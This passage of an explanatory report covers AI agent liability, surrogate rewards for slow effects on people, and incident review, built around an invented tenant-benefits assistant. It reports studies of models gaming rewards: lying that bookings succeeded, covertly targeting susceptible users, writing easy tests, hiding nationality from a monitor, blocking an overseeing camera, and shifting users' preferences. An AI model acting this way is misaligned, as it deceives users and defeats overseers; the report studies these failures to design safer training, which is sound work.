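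Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly courts describe it. Nobody could predict that an assistant would skim one guidance page and overlook one document, but a developer could predict that it might submit incomplete claims, and could test for this. *Hughes* supports the broader description, but the description should not be so broad that any harm qualifies. "The agent may do something bad" is always foreseeable, and a developer cannot use it to decide which precautions to take.

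Andrew Selbst raised a different difficulty in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020). People who rely on AI may be unable to predict or detect its particular errors, so it can be hard to say what a careful user should have done. If the benefits officer had accepted an AI system's income figure that showed no visible sign of a mistake, the officer might not have been careless. The case for holding the developer or the office responsible would then matter more.

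*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a report by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey for the research organisation RAND, concludes that existing negligence law already exposes AI developers to substantial liability if they take too little care, and that failing to use the industry's leading safety practices could increase that exposure. The report also stresses how uncertain it is how courts would rule, since they have decided few comparable cases and the law differs between states.

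Negligence law has an advantage in cases about AI agents because it focuses on precautions. A court can consider whether the company tested for missing documents, displayed warnings or monitored refusals, without deciding whether the assistant had intentions. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin similarly argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts should apply objective standards of conduct to the people and companies that use AI. But a claimant needs evidence of what the company did and what a better precaution would have achieved. Much of that evidence is in the agent's trajectories and test results, so a company that keeps no logs could be harder to sue unless courts penalise missing records.

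### Which limits belong in training

Developers would be mistaken to copy most of the rules of proximate cause into an agent's reward so that the agent receives no penalty for harms that a court would attribute to someone else.

Ignoring coincidences is the main exception. Suppose the assistant tells the tenant to visit the benefits office, and a falling roof tile injures the tenant on the way. If the advice did not raise the risk of such injuries, the penalty for the injury would average out over many runs, so removing it only reduces the noise. But the developer has to be right that the injury was a coincidence. If the assistant regularly sends people past a building with loose tiles, it should learn to choose another route.

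The rule on superseding causes is the most dangerous one to copy. Suppose an assistant can save a little work by keeping tenants' bank details in an unprotected folder. Thieves then steal the details of 1 tenant in 100, and each of those tenants loses $5,000, so the expected harm is $50 per tenant. If the assistant's reward excluded losses caused by later criminals, it would learn to use the folder. More generally, an agent trained this way could learn to cause harm through other people, as long as their conduct was bad enough to cancel its penalty.

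Foreseeability is useful to an overseer, but training should also include harms that nobody foresaw, so that the agent can learn from them. A court may excuse a company for the first accident of its kind because it considers punishment unfair, but adjusting a model's parameters after the accident is not unfair in the same way.

A court may ignore a negligible contribution to one person's illness, but applying the same rule to an AI agent's reward needs care. If a feed used by 100 million people raises each person's risk of depression by 0.01 percentage points, it causes 10,000 extra cases. A reward with a per-user threshold above that increase would count none of them.

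Vulnerable people's losses should count in full, as they do under the thin-skull rule. Suppose an error costs 99 of 100 tenants $1,000 each and costs the other, who is already ill, $50,000. The average loss is $1,490. If the developer dismissed the largest loss as abnormal, the agent would learn from an average about a third too low. Courts apply the rule to compensate the person who was hurt, but using it in training would also give the agent the correct average.

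## Rewarding an agent for slow effects on people

A developer can't fully count every tenant's losses until they happen, and the eviction comes eight months after the assistant sends the claim. By then, the developer may have retrained the assistant several times or replaced it. Training therefore has to use something available sooner, such as an early measurement, a simulated outcome or an overseer's forecast. These substitutes are least reliable when the outcome depends on what people come to believe or want.

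### Early measurements in place of late outcomes

Statisticians call an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate. Cancer researchers, for example, often measure tumour size because waiting to compare survival would take years. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates into a single prediction of the later outcome, using two sets of data. One comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and their surrogates, but not the final outcome. The other comes from older records and includes the surrogates and the final outcome, but not who was treated.

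1. The analyst uses the older records to build a model that predicts the final outcome from the surrogates. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. The analyst calculates the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. The difference between the average index of the treated group and that of the comparison group is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose the surrogate is whether the benefits office approves a tenant's claim within a month. In the older records, 95 per cent of tenants with approved claims still had their homes a year later, compared with 50 per cent of those whose claims the office refused. In an experiment, a new version of the assistant raises the approval rate from 80 to 90 per cent. The estimated effect on the chance of keeping the home is

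(0.90 − 0.80) × (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.045

or 4.5 more homes saved for every 100 tenants, and the developer learns this about a year early.

The estimate is correct under three conditions. The experiment must assign the versions at random, or at least in a way unrelated to the tenants' prospects after adjusting for recorded differences. The new version must affect the outcome only through the surrogates (surrogacy). The surrogates must predict the outcome equally well in the older records and in the experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

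Surrogacy would fail if the new assistant won approvals by asking for too little money, because tenants with approved claims would still fall behind on rent. Comparability would fail if rents had risen sharply since the older records. Athey and colleagues prove that no one can detect either failure from the two sets of data, since neither set records both the treatment and the final outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters using data from three other sites. The predicted effects were close to the real ones. For average employment, the standard errors were also 35 per cent smaller than with the real long-term results, because the prediction leaves out many chance events in later years. They suggest building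 a library of surrogates that have worked for similar programmes. This may be harder for AI agents, because a new version can behave in ways that no earlier version did.

### A surrogate that points the wrong way

In another invented case, the surrogate is a thumbs-up from the tenant. The assistant either reassures tenants that their claims look fine or warns them about problems. It reassures most tenants with steady incomes and warns most tenants with irregular ones. The developer has no record of anyone's income.

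| Tenant's income | Assistant's answer | Tenants | Gave a thumbs-up | Kept the home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Reassurance | 800 | 90% | 90% |
| Steady | Warning | 200 | 60% | 95% |
| Irregular | Reassurance | 200 | 60% | 40% |
| Irregular | Warning | 800 | 30% | 50% |

Assume that within each row, tenants who gave a thumbs-up were neither more nor less likely to keep their homes than the others.

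Reassurance lowers the chance of keeping the home by 5 percentage points for tenants with steady incomes and by 10 points for the others, an average of 7.5 points, perhaps because reassured tenants do not correct their claims. But without the income column, reassurance, thumbs-up ratings and keeping the home are all positively correlated. Reassured tenants gave a thumbs-up 84 per cent of the time, and warned tenants 36 per cent. Of the tenants who gave a thumbs-up, 77.5 per cent kept their homes, compared with 57.5 per cent of the rest. Reassured tenants also kept their homes more often than warned ones, by 80 to 59 per cent.

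An experiment that randomised the answers but measured only the ratings would not correct the mistake. Reassurance raises the thumbs-up rate by 30 points in both income groups, so the surrogate index predicts an effect of

0.30 × (0.775 − 0.575) = +0.06

which is a gain of 6 points instead of a loss of 7.5.

The estimate has two faults. Income affects both the ratings and the outcome, which makes ratings look like a sign of security. Warnings also protect homes in a way that ratings do not measure. If the developer recorded income and built a separate prediction for each income group, the estimate would change to a loss of about 0.6 points, which has the right sign but is less than a tenth of the real harm.

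Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change to an online service could raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention. Hidden factors can mislead the analyst in this way even if the early measurements capture every way the change affects the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops an alternative method for data with hidden factors.

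### What online platforms have learned

Online platforms have more experience with surrogates than AI developers do, because they run thousands of short experiments a year but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The platforms' standard problem is to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users in six months, given one week of clicks, comments and return visits. The paper notes that AI developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a chatbot.

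Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time. In 95 per cent of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. However, according to *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), about 79 per cent of the two-month results were not statistically significant, so a company that never launched anything would have agreed with the two-month decision at least that often.

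By a stricter standard in the same Netflix study, 79 per cent of the changes that Netflix would have approved using the surrogate index also had a significant benefit at two months. Netflix would have approved 65 per cent of all the changes with such a benefit. It could make up for the ones it missed by running about 53 per cent more tests, which is possible in principle because each test would take two weeks instead of two months.

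Reversals do happen, particularly when a company changes how it treats low-quality content. Sigerson and colleagues give several examples.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, from some users' feeds | About 0.4% more posts viewed after one month | Less activity overall after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time than the comparison group after three months |
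| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

Companies that judged these changes by their first month would have made the wrong choice each time, at least by their own measures of success.

The experts generally preferred simple surrogates. The early value of the outcome, such as daily users in the first week, is often hard to improve on, and staff can understand why it changed. They also preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments rather than from ordinary user records. Someone with a lot of free time may use a service heavily now and also stay for years, but getting a busy person to use it more this week won't give them more free time, so it may not make them stay. In a 21-month experiment with advertising on the music service Pandora, several methods based on ordinary records gave biased estimates of the long-term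 effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. But learning surrogates from experiments requires many long experiments, which few companies have.

A well-chosen surrogate can still be much better than a crude one. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for deciding which customers to target. A rule trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

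Training optimizes a surrogate much harder than these experiments do. One workshop participant described how a company might find that people who are active on day 7 are also likely to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60. Reinforcement learning searches systematically for actions like this, because it strengthens whatever behavior raises the reward. A surrogate reliable enough for choosing between two versions of a product may therefore be a poor reward for an agent.

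The platforms' long-term outcomes are also mostly business results. People may use a service every day for years and wish they had not, yet they would count as successes even if the platform could forecast daily users perfectly.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

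The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

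Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

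The episode is strong evidence that immediate ratings can mislead a release decision. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because OpenAI gave no results for the same update without that reward. The company noticed the problem within days because flattery is easy to see in a conversation. Slow damage to users' friendships or finances from a model's advice would have taken much longer to notice.

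### Showing evaluators a simulated outcome

If immediate ratings are too optimistic and real outcomes come too late, a developer can simulate the outcome and then ask for a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", tested this on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and courses.

In the shopping task, a simulated customer wants a television with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about three products. The customer decides what to buy, if anything. A second language model then works out the result, such as whether the television has the feature. A simulated evaluator sees this result before comparing the chatbot's answer with another one, and the chatbot is trained on these comparisons.

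The method is meant to stop the chatbot from earning a high rating by raising false hopes. Evaluators who immediately rate the conversation have to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can distort that prediction by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. In the simulation, the chatbot's claims do not change whether the television has the feature.

Chatbots trained on immediate ratings became less useful even as their ratings rose. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. The researchers scored a purchase −1 if it did not meet the person's requirement. Otherwise, they scored it between 0 and 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0.

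| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In a test with real people, one chatbot served them far better than the other, although they were about equally satisfied with both at first. But the outcome was unusually easy to simulate, because a single fact about the product determined whether the customer had made a mistake. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated chains of events would need more elaborate simulations.

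The tenant's eight months would be a much harder case, partly because the chatbot's words can affect the outcome. A television has the same resolution whatever the chatbot says about it, but a simulated landlord may react to the wording of a letter the chatbot wrote. Training could then teach the chatbot to write whatever placates the simulated landlord, even if no real landlord would respond that way.

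### When an agent can change what people want

So far we have assumed that the person's wishes stay the same while the agent tries to satisfy them. But over months of use, an agent can change those wishes. If its reward depends on how satisfied people are later, it can get more reward by making them easier to satisfy.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one earns the system a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later one at +100. Over three steps, the system earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than it would earn by leaving him alone. A system trained to maximise the total of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three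 steps ahead.

They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases, in which the agent can permanently change a person from one set of preferences to another. If the average reward the agent can eventually get after the change is higher than the best it could get without it, then an agent that plans far enough ahead gets more total reward by influencing the person. For example, if changing someone's tastes loses the agent 50 points once and then gains it 1 extra point a day, any agent that plans more than 50 days ahead will get more reward by making the change.

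A developer might try to solve this by choosing which version of the person should judge the agent. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find problems with all of them. The table shows five of the rules.

| Who judges the agent | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each moment | The agent gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | The agent may make any change that the person ends up approving of |
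| The person at the beginning | The agent may lock in early preferences, or pursue an old ambition that now makes the person miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | The agent gets no credit for helping the person improve beyond that, and may still influence them in unwanted ways |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must do at least as well as without the agent | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |

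Their examples are deliberately simple and use assumed numbers. They show that the incentive exists, but not how often a real system would find a way to act on it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report an experiment that comes closer to practice. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in conversations covering four situations.

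- Users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and rated the model more highly if they did it and enjoyed it. The model learned to play down the risks.
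- Users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

These behaviours appeared after a few rounds of training. In the first situation, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Such a model looks safe on average, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between it and the original model.

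The usual remedies were only partly effective. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some cases, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage users from travelling, which is harder to detect.

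The simulated users rewarded bad answers by design, so the experiment does not show how many real users would do so. But given the finding about the 2 per cent, a model used by a billion people needs only a small minority of such users to learn from. The conversations were also very short. In exploratory runs with up to 10 steps, training was unstable and did not produce much more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer tasks improve, but their results mainly show that immediate feedback is enough to produce harmful behaviour.

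### Leaving some effects out of the reward

One response is to stop crediting an agent for anything it achieves by changing people's beliefs or preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a way to do this without ignoring everything else the agent achieves. The developer first marks some parts of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be like and easy to do damage by deliberately manipulating them. A person's political beliefs are an example. The training program then calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after a reference action. With *Z* for the delicate part,

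credit = *R*(action taken, *Z* after reference action) − *R*(reference action, *Z* after reference action)

The action therefore gets credit only for effects that do not pass through *Z*.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. When the program calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, the short path is worth nothing even after the push, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it responds to such changes but has no reason to cause them.

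The agent earns 9 fewer points of measured reward by avoiding the push, as intended. A penalty for pushing people into rivers would be simpler in this case, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty, such as changes in someone's tastes.

They also tested it on a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users' preferences were delicate but their loyalty to the service was not, so the recommender could still earn credit for winning their loyalty with good recommendations. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing recommendation accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time.

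The preferences still drifted. The simulation assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. An agent with no incentive to change people can still change them as a side effect, and its reward does not discourage this. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where such side effects are unlikely to be harmful, which is hard to prove.

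The method also requires the developer to know what the reward would have been if the agent had acted but the person's beliefs had developed as though it had not. No experiment can create that combination for effects that unfold over several steps, so the developer needs a simulator or strong assumptions.

Marking people's beliefs as delicate would remove credit for good influence along with bad. Suppose the tenant's assistant explains how appeals work, and the tenant uses this knowledge to get the refusal overturned. The explanation helped only by changing what the tenant believed, so the assistant would get no credit for the benefit. An agent trained this way would also have little reason to be good at teaching or therapy, which work mainly by changing what people think.

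### Rewarding foresight instead of results

MONA, which replaces later rewards with an overseer's forecast, lets an agent get credit for good influence if the overseer can see why it is good. For example, an overseer could approve of explaining appeals to the tenant without waiting to see whether the tenant wins one. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

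*MONA* reports three experiments that compare this with ordinary reinforcement learning. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better, because easy tests no longer brought the model a later benefit.

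In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve the loan. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than an agent could without using nationality. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without using it, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

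In the third experiment, an agent in a simple grid earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. It could earn more by first blocking the camera that was supposed to end the task after one box. The further ahead the agent planned, the more likely it was to block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well.

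MONA's main drawback is that an agent cannot learn a good strategy unless its overseer recognises it as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that looked like a mistake to top players. An agent trained on their approval would probably never have learned to play it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, which strengthens the case for using MONA but also makes the lost performance more valuable.

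The protection also depends on keeping results out of the approval. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its wording, because doing so led the other model to better decisions. The paper therefore ranks possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

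1. The overseer judges whether the action would help if the overseer completed the task personally.
2. The overseer judges whether the action will help, given that the agent will continue.
3. A more capable forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes that judgement.
4. The overseer completes the task in a simulation and uses the result.
5. The agent completes the task in a simulation.
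6. The overseer waits for the real result, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

Simulated hindsight belongs near the bottom of this list, and *MONA* criticises it for that reason. The disagreement is partly about which failure matters more. Liang and colleagues wanted to stop a chatbot from pleasing people with a single misleading answer. MONA does not prevent this, because one answer can also mislead an overseer. It targets plans in which an early action prepares a later deception. Simulated hindsight has the better evidence for a chatbot that gives shopping advice, but the danger that an agent will learn to exploit the simulation is more serious when the agent acts on its own for weeks.

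None of MONA's experiments involved slow effects on people. The two experiments that used language models lasted two steps each, and an overseer could in principle have understood everything that mattered in them.

### Slow harms that nobody foresees

The strongest argument against withholding credit for slow effects is that it leaves an agent with no trained reason to avoid slow harms. Suppose a companion app can reply to a lonely user in two ways. Overseers give the warmer reply 1 more point of approval, but it also makes users a little less likely to see their friends, which over a year does damage worth 3 points per reply. MONA would reinforce the warmer reply, and a path-specific objective that treated the user's attachment to the app as delicate would not discourage it.

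Evidence from recommender systems suggests this danger is realistic. An overseer at Facebook who saw the first month's results could reasonably have approved of removing the checks on clickbait. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show that planning further ahead can make an agent's influence *less* harmful. A recommender that plans only one step ahead shows clickbait because people click on it, but one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it because disappointed users click less later.

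A longer view therefore helps only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. A developer who extends the reward from a week to a year will catch the harm from clickbait, because disappointed people stop clicking, but may encourage conversions like Bob's, because he ends up giving higher ratings.

A developer could instead use slow outcomes to inform the overseers. If a year-long study shows that the warmer replies isolate people, the developer can tell overseers to stop approving such replies, and the next version of the app will learn from the new approvals. The agent's later results never become its reward, and people have to understand the harm before the training changes. However, the harm continues until someone discovers it. The safeguard is also lost if the developer automates the process, because a program that continually adjusts approval to match whatever led to good outcomes would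 be another surrogate index, which an agent could learn to exploit.

How the developer records the outcome also matters. If the reward depends on whether tenants say they are content a year later, the assistant can gain by persuading them to accept losing their homes. Basing the reward on court records of evictions removes that incentive, but the assistant could still improve the records by harmful means, such as talking tenants into ruinous loans to pay the rent. An overseer would therefore have to judge its methods as well.

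For the tenant's assistant, it is probably best to reward outcomes like these, which do not depend on anyone's opinion, and to use overseers' approval to judge how the assistant persuades and advises people. The developer could measure slower changes in tenants' attitudes by giving a random group of them an older version for a year. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate works. The results would come too late to train the version being tested, but they could show the developer which slow harms the next version's overseers should look for.

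## Reviewing an incident after the fact

A year-long experiment can show how an assistant affects tenants on average. When one tenant has lost a home, though, the people involved want to know what went wrong in that case, and a reviewer has to work it out from records that other people made for other purposes.

### From the event to a finding

Most methods of review go through the same five stages, whatever names they use.

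1. **Fix the event.** The reviewer writes down what happened, to whom and when, without explaining it. "The tenant lost the home in month eight" is suitable. "The assistant mishandled a claim" is not, because it already contains a verdict.
2. **Build the timeline.** The reviewer puts the actions in order, notes which record supports each one and marks the gaps. Here the largest gap is the period between the refusal and the landlord's filing, when the tenant might have appealed.
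3. **Separate contributing factors from the conditions that allowed them.** The missing document and the wrong income figure are contributing factors. The conditions include a claims website that never showed the assistant the full list of documents, and a developer that scored each claim as a success once it went off.
4. **Test each link.** Replay can show whether the website's layout led to the omission. The office's decision record can show whether the income figure mattered. For the landlord, the reviewer has only letters, the landlord's own account and knowledge of what landlords usually do.
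5. **Recommend changes**, and say which link each change would break.

Factors and conditions can both be causes under the formal definitions, but they differ in practice. A factor is specific to one case, while a condition will still be there for the next tenant, so changing a condition usually prevents more harm.

Sidhu and colleagues list two open problems in defining an AI incident: when it begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Suppose the website led the assistant to omit the same document from 400 claims that were then refused. A reviewer who treats each refusal as a separate incident will find 400 different combinations of officers and landlords, and is less likely to trace the refusals to the website than a reviewer who treats the repeated omission as one incident.

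### Probable cause and failed controls

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other major transport accidents, ends its investigations with a statement of probable cause, often followed by contributing factors. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The board found that the probable cause was that the operator behind the wheel failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

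Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a different method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. The analyst maps who was supposed to control what, and what feedback they received. For each controller, the analyst asks why its behaviour made sense at the time. The analyst does not name a probable cause. Leveson argues that investigators looking for one tend to stop as soon as they find somebody convenient to blame.

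In the tenant case, a probable-cause statement might read: "The office refused rent support after an incomplete claim and an incorrect income entry. The website's design and the developer's failure to track refusals contributed." The landlord's filing passes every formal test of causation, but it would probably appear only in the timeline because investigators tend to pick out departures from good practice.

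A CAST analysis, with some further invented details, would look like this.

| Controller | What it should have prevented | Why the control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | An incomplete claim | It never saw the full list of documents |
| Developer | Repeated omissions | It received no news of refusals or evictions |
| Benefits officer | A wrong income figure | Nobody checked the entry |
| Benefits office | Refusal of tenants who qualify | It refused faulty claims without contacting the tenant |
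| Court | Avoidable evictions | It had no information about the refused claim |

The last two rows show the main advantage of CAST, because a safeguard that nobody built does not appear in a timeline. The method's weakness is that every accident has an almost unlimited number of missing safeguards, and it has no formula for deciding which ones mattered. A reviewer can partly fix this by checking whether each proposed safeguard would have helped given the other faults in the case. A complete list of documents on the website would not have saved this tenant's home, because the wrong income figure would still have led to refusal. A phone call to the tenant before any refusal could have caught both errors.

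In practice, the two traditions overlap. The board's findings on Uber cover much of what a CAST analyst would look for. The main difference is that the board ranks the causes, putting the operator first and the company's decisions second.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Both methods depend on the judgement of people who already know the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an unfamiliar war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, with four possible outcomes. People who were not told the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still overestimated the probability of the outcome he had given them.

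Later research has supported this effect, known as hindsight bias. A 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues covered 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Jieying Chen and colleagues replicated Fischhoff's second experiment in 2021.

Outcome bias is a different mistake: judging a choice by its result, even when you know exactly how risky it was. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a doctor decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients but otherwise relieves pain and adds years of life. Students rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the stated risk was the same.

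The original effect was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, but Gilad Feldman and colleagues found an effect of about 0.8 in a 2023 replication with 692 people. One likely reason for the difference is that the students in 1988 rated both versions and could try to be consistent, while each person in the replication saw only one, as a reviewer does. The bias appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

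Hindsight can also affect legal judgements. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about a quarter said yes. A second group learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and more than half found the city negligent. Instructing people to ignore hindsight made little difference.

### Judging a choice on what was known

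The usual remedy is to judge a decision on what the decision-maker knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. This is easier with AI agents in one respect, because a good record of an agent's trajectory shows what information it had at each step. One member of a review team could cut the record off just before the disputed action and remove any mention of the outcome. Other reviewers could then judge the agent's options, ideally with the case placed in a batch that includes similar cases that ended well. Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently reduces hindsight bias, though it does not remove it.

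What the assistant could easily have found out matters as much as what it knew. The reviewer should criticise its ignorance if it skimmed a guidance page when the full list of documents was one click away, but not if the website never displayed the list.

Reviewers should still learn from outcomes. Suppose the assistant had good reason to think that the online portal loses either 2 or 12 per cent of claims, with equal probability, and knew that the post loses 10 per cent. The portal's expected loss rate was then 7 per cent, so it was the better choice. Then the portal loses the claim. That is six times as likely if the true rate is 12 per cent, so the probability of the higher rate rises from 1/2 to 6/7, and the expected loss rate rises to

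(6/7 × 12) + (1/7 × 2) ≈ 10.6 per cent

The assistant should therefore send the next claim by post, but this does not make its first choice a mistake. A review that records only "wrong route" would not distinguish between these two findings.

### What EU law requires

Some reviews are compulsory. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to report a serious incident to the authorities once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The report is due within 15 days after the provider, or the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first, as long as a complete one follows.

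The provider must then investigate without delay. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer that hurriedly retrained the assistant after an accident might destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) uses the but-for test to decide whether there is a causal link, and applies it to the harm "in its concrete form". This wording widens the test, because an error that only brought the eviction forward from month ten to month eight would still count as a cause.

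The link between an AI system and the harm can also be indirect. The law firm Latham & Watkins cites the draft's example of an AI system that analyses medical data wrongly and causes harm only after a clinician acts on the analysis. A later human decision therefore does not remove the duty to report.

This test has a problem with overlapping faults. Suppose the assistant and an AI system at the benefits office each made an error that was enough on its own to cause the refusal. The loss would still have happened if only one of them had made its error, so both providers could conclude that they had nothing to report. At first, though, each provider would probably know only about its own system's error, so a causal link would look reasonably likely and the provider should report the incident. The Commission could fix the problem by adding that a malfunction also counts if it was enough, together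 with the other conditions present, to cause the harm, as in Wright's NESS test.

Article 73 probably would not cover the tenant's own assistant. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, but not a tool that helps a tenant apply. Losing a rented home also does not clearly fit the Act's categories of serious harm, which cover health, critical infrastructure, property, the environment and legal duties that protect fundamental rights.

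Article 73 set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance, but the European Commission did not publish the draft until that September. At the time, it expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. The rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III now apply only from 2 December 2027, so the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect on those systems before then.

### Records and who holds them

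A reviewer can test a causal link only if somebody kept the right records, and no single organisation holds all of them.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory, with instructions, tool results and any written reasoning | What the agent saw and did | Developer or the company using the agent |
| Model version, settings and saved states | Whether a different step would have changed the result | Developer |
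| Permissions and changes to the task | What the agent could do, and who allowed it | Company using the agent |
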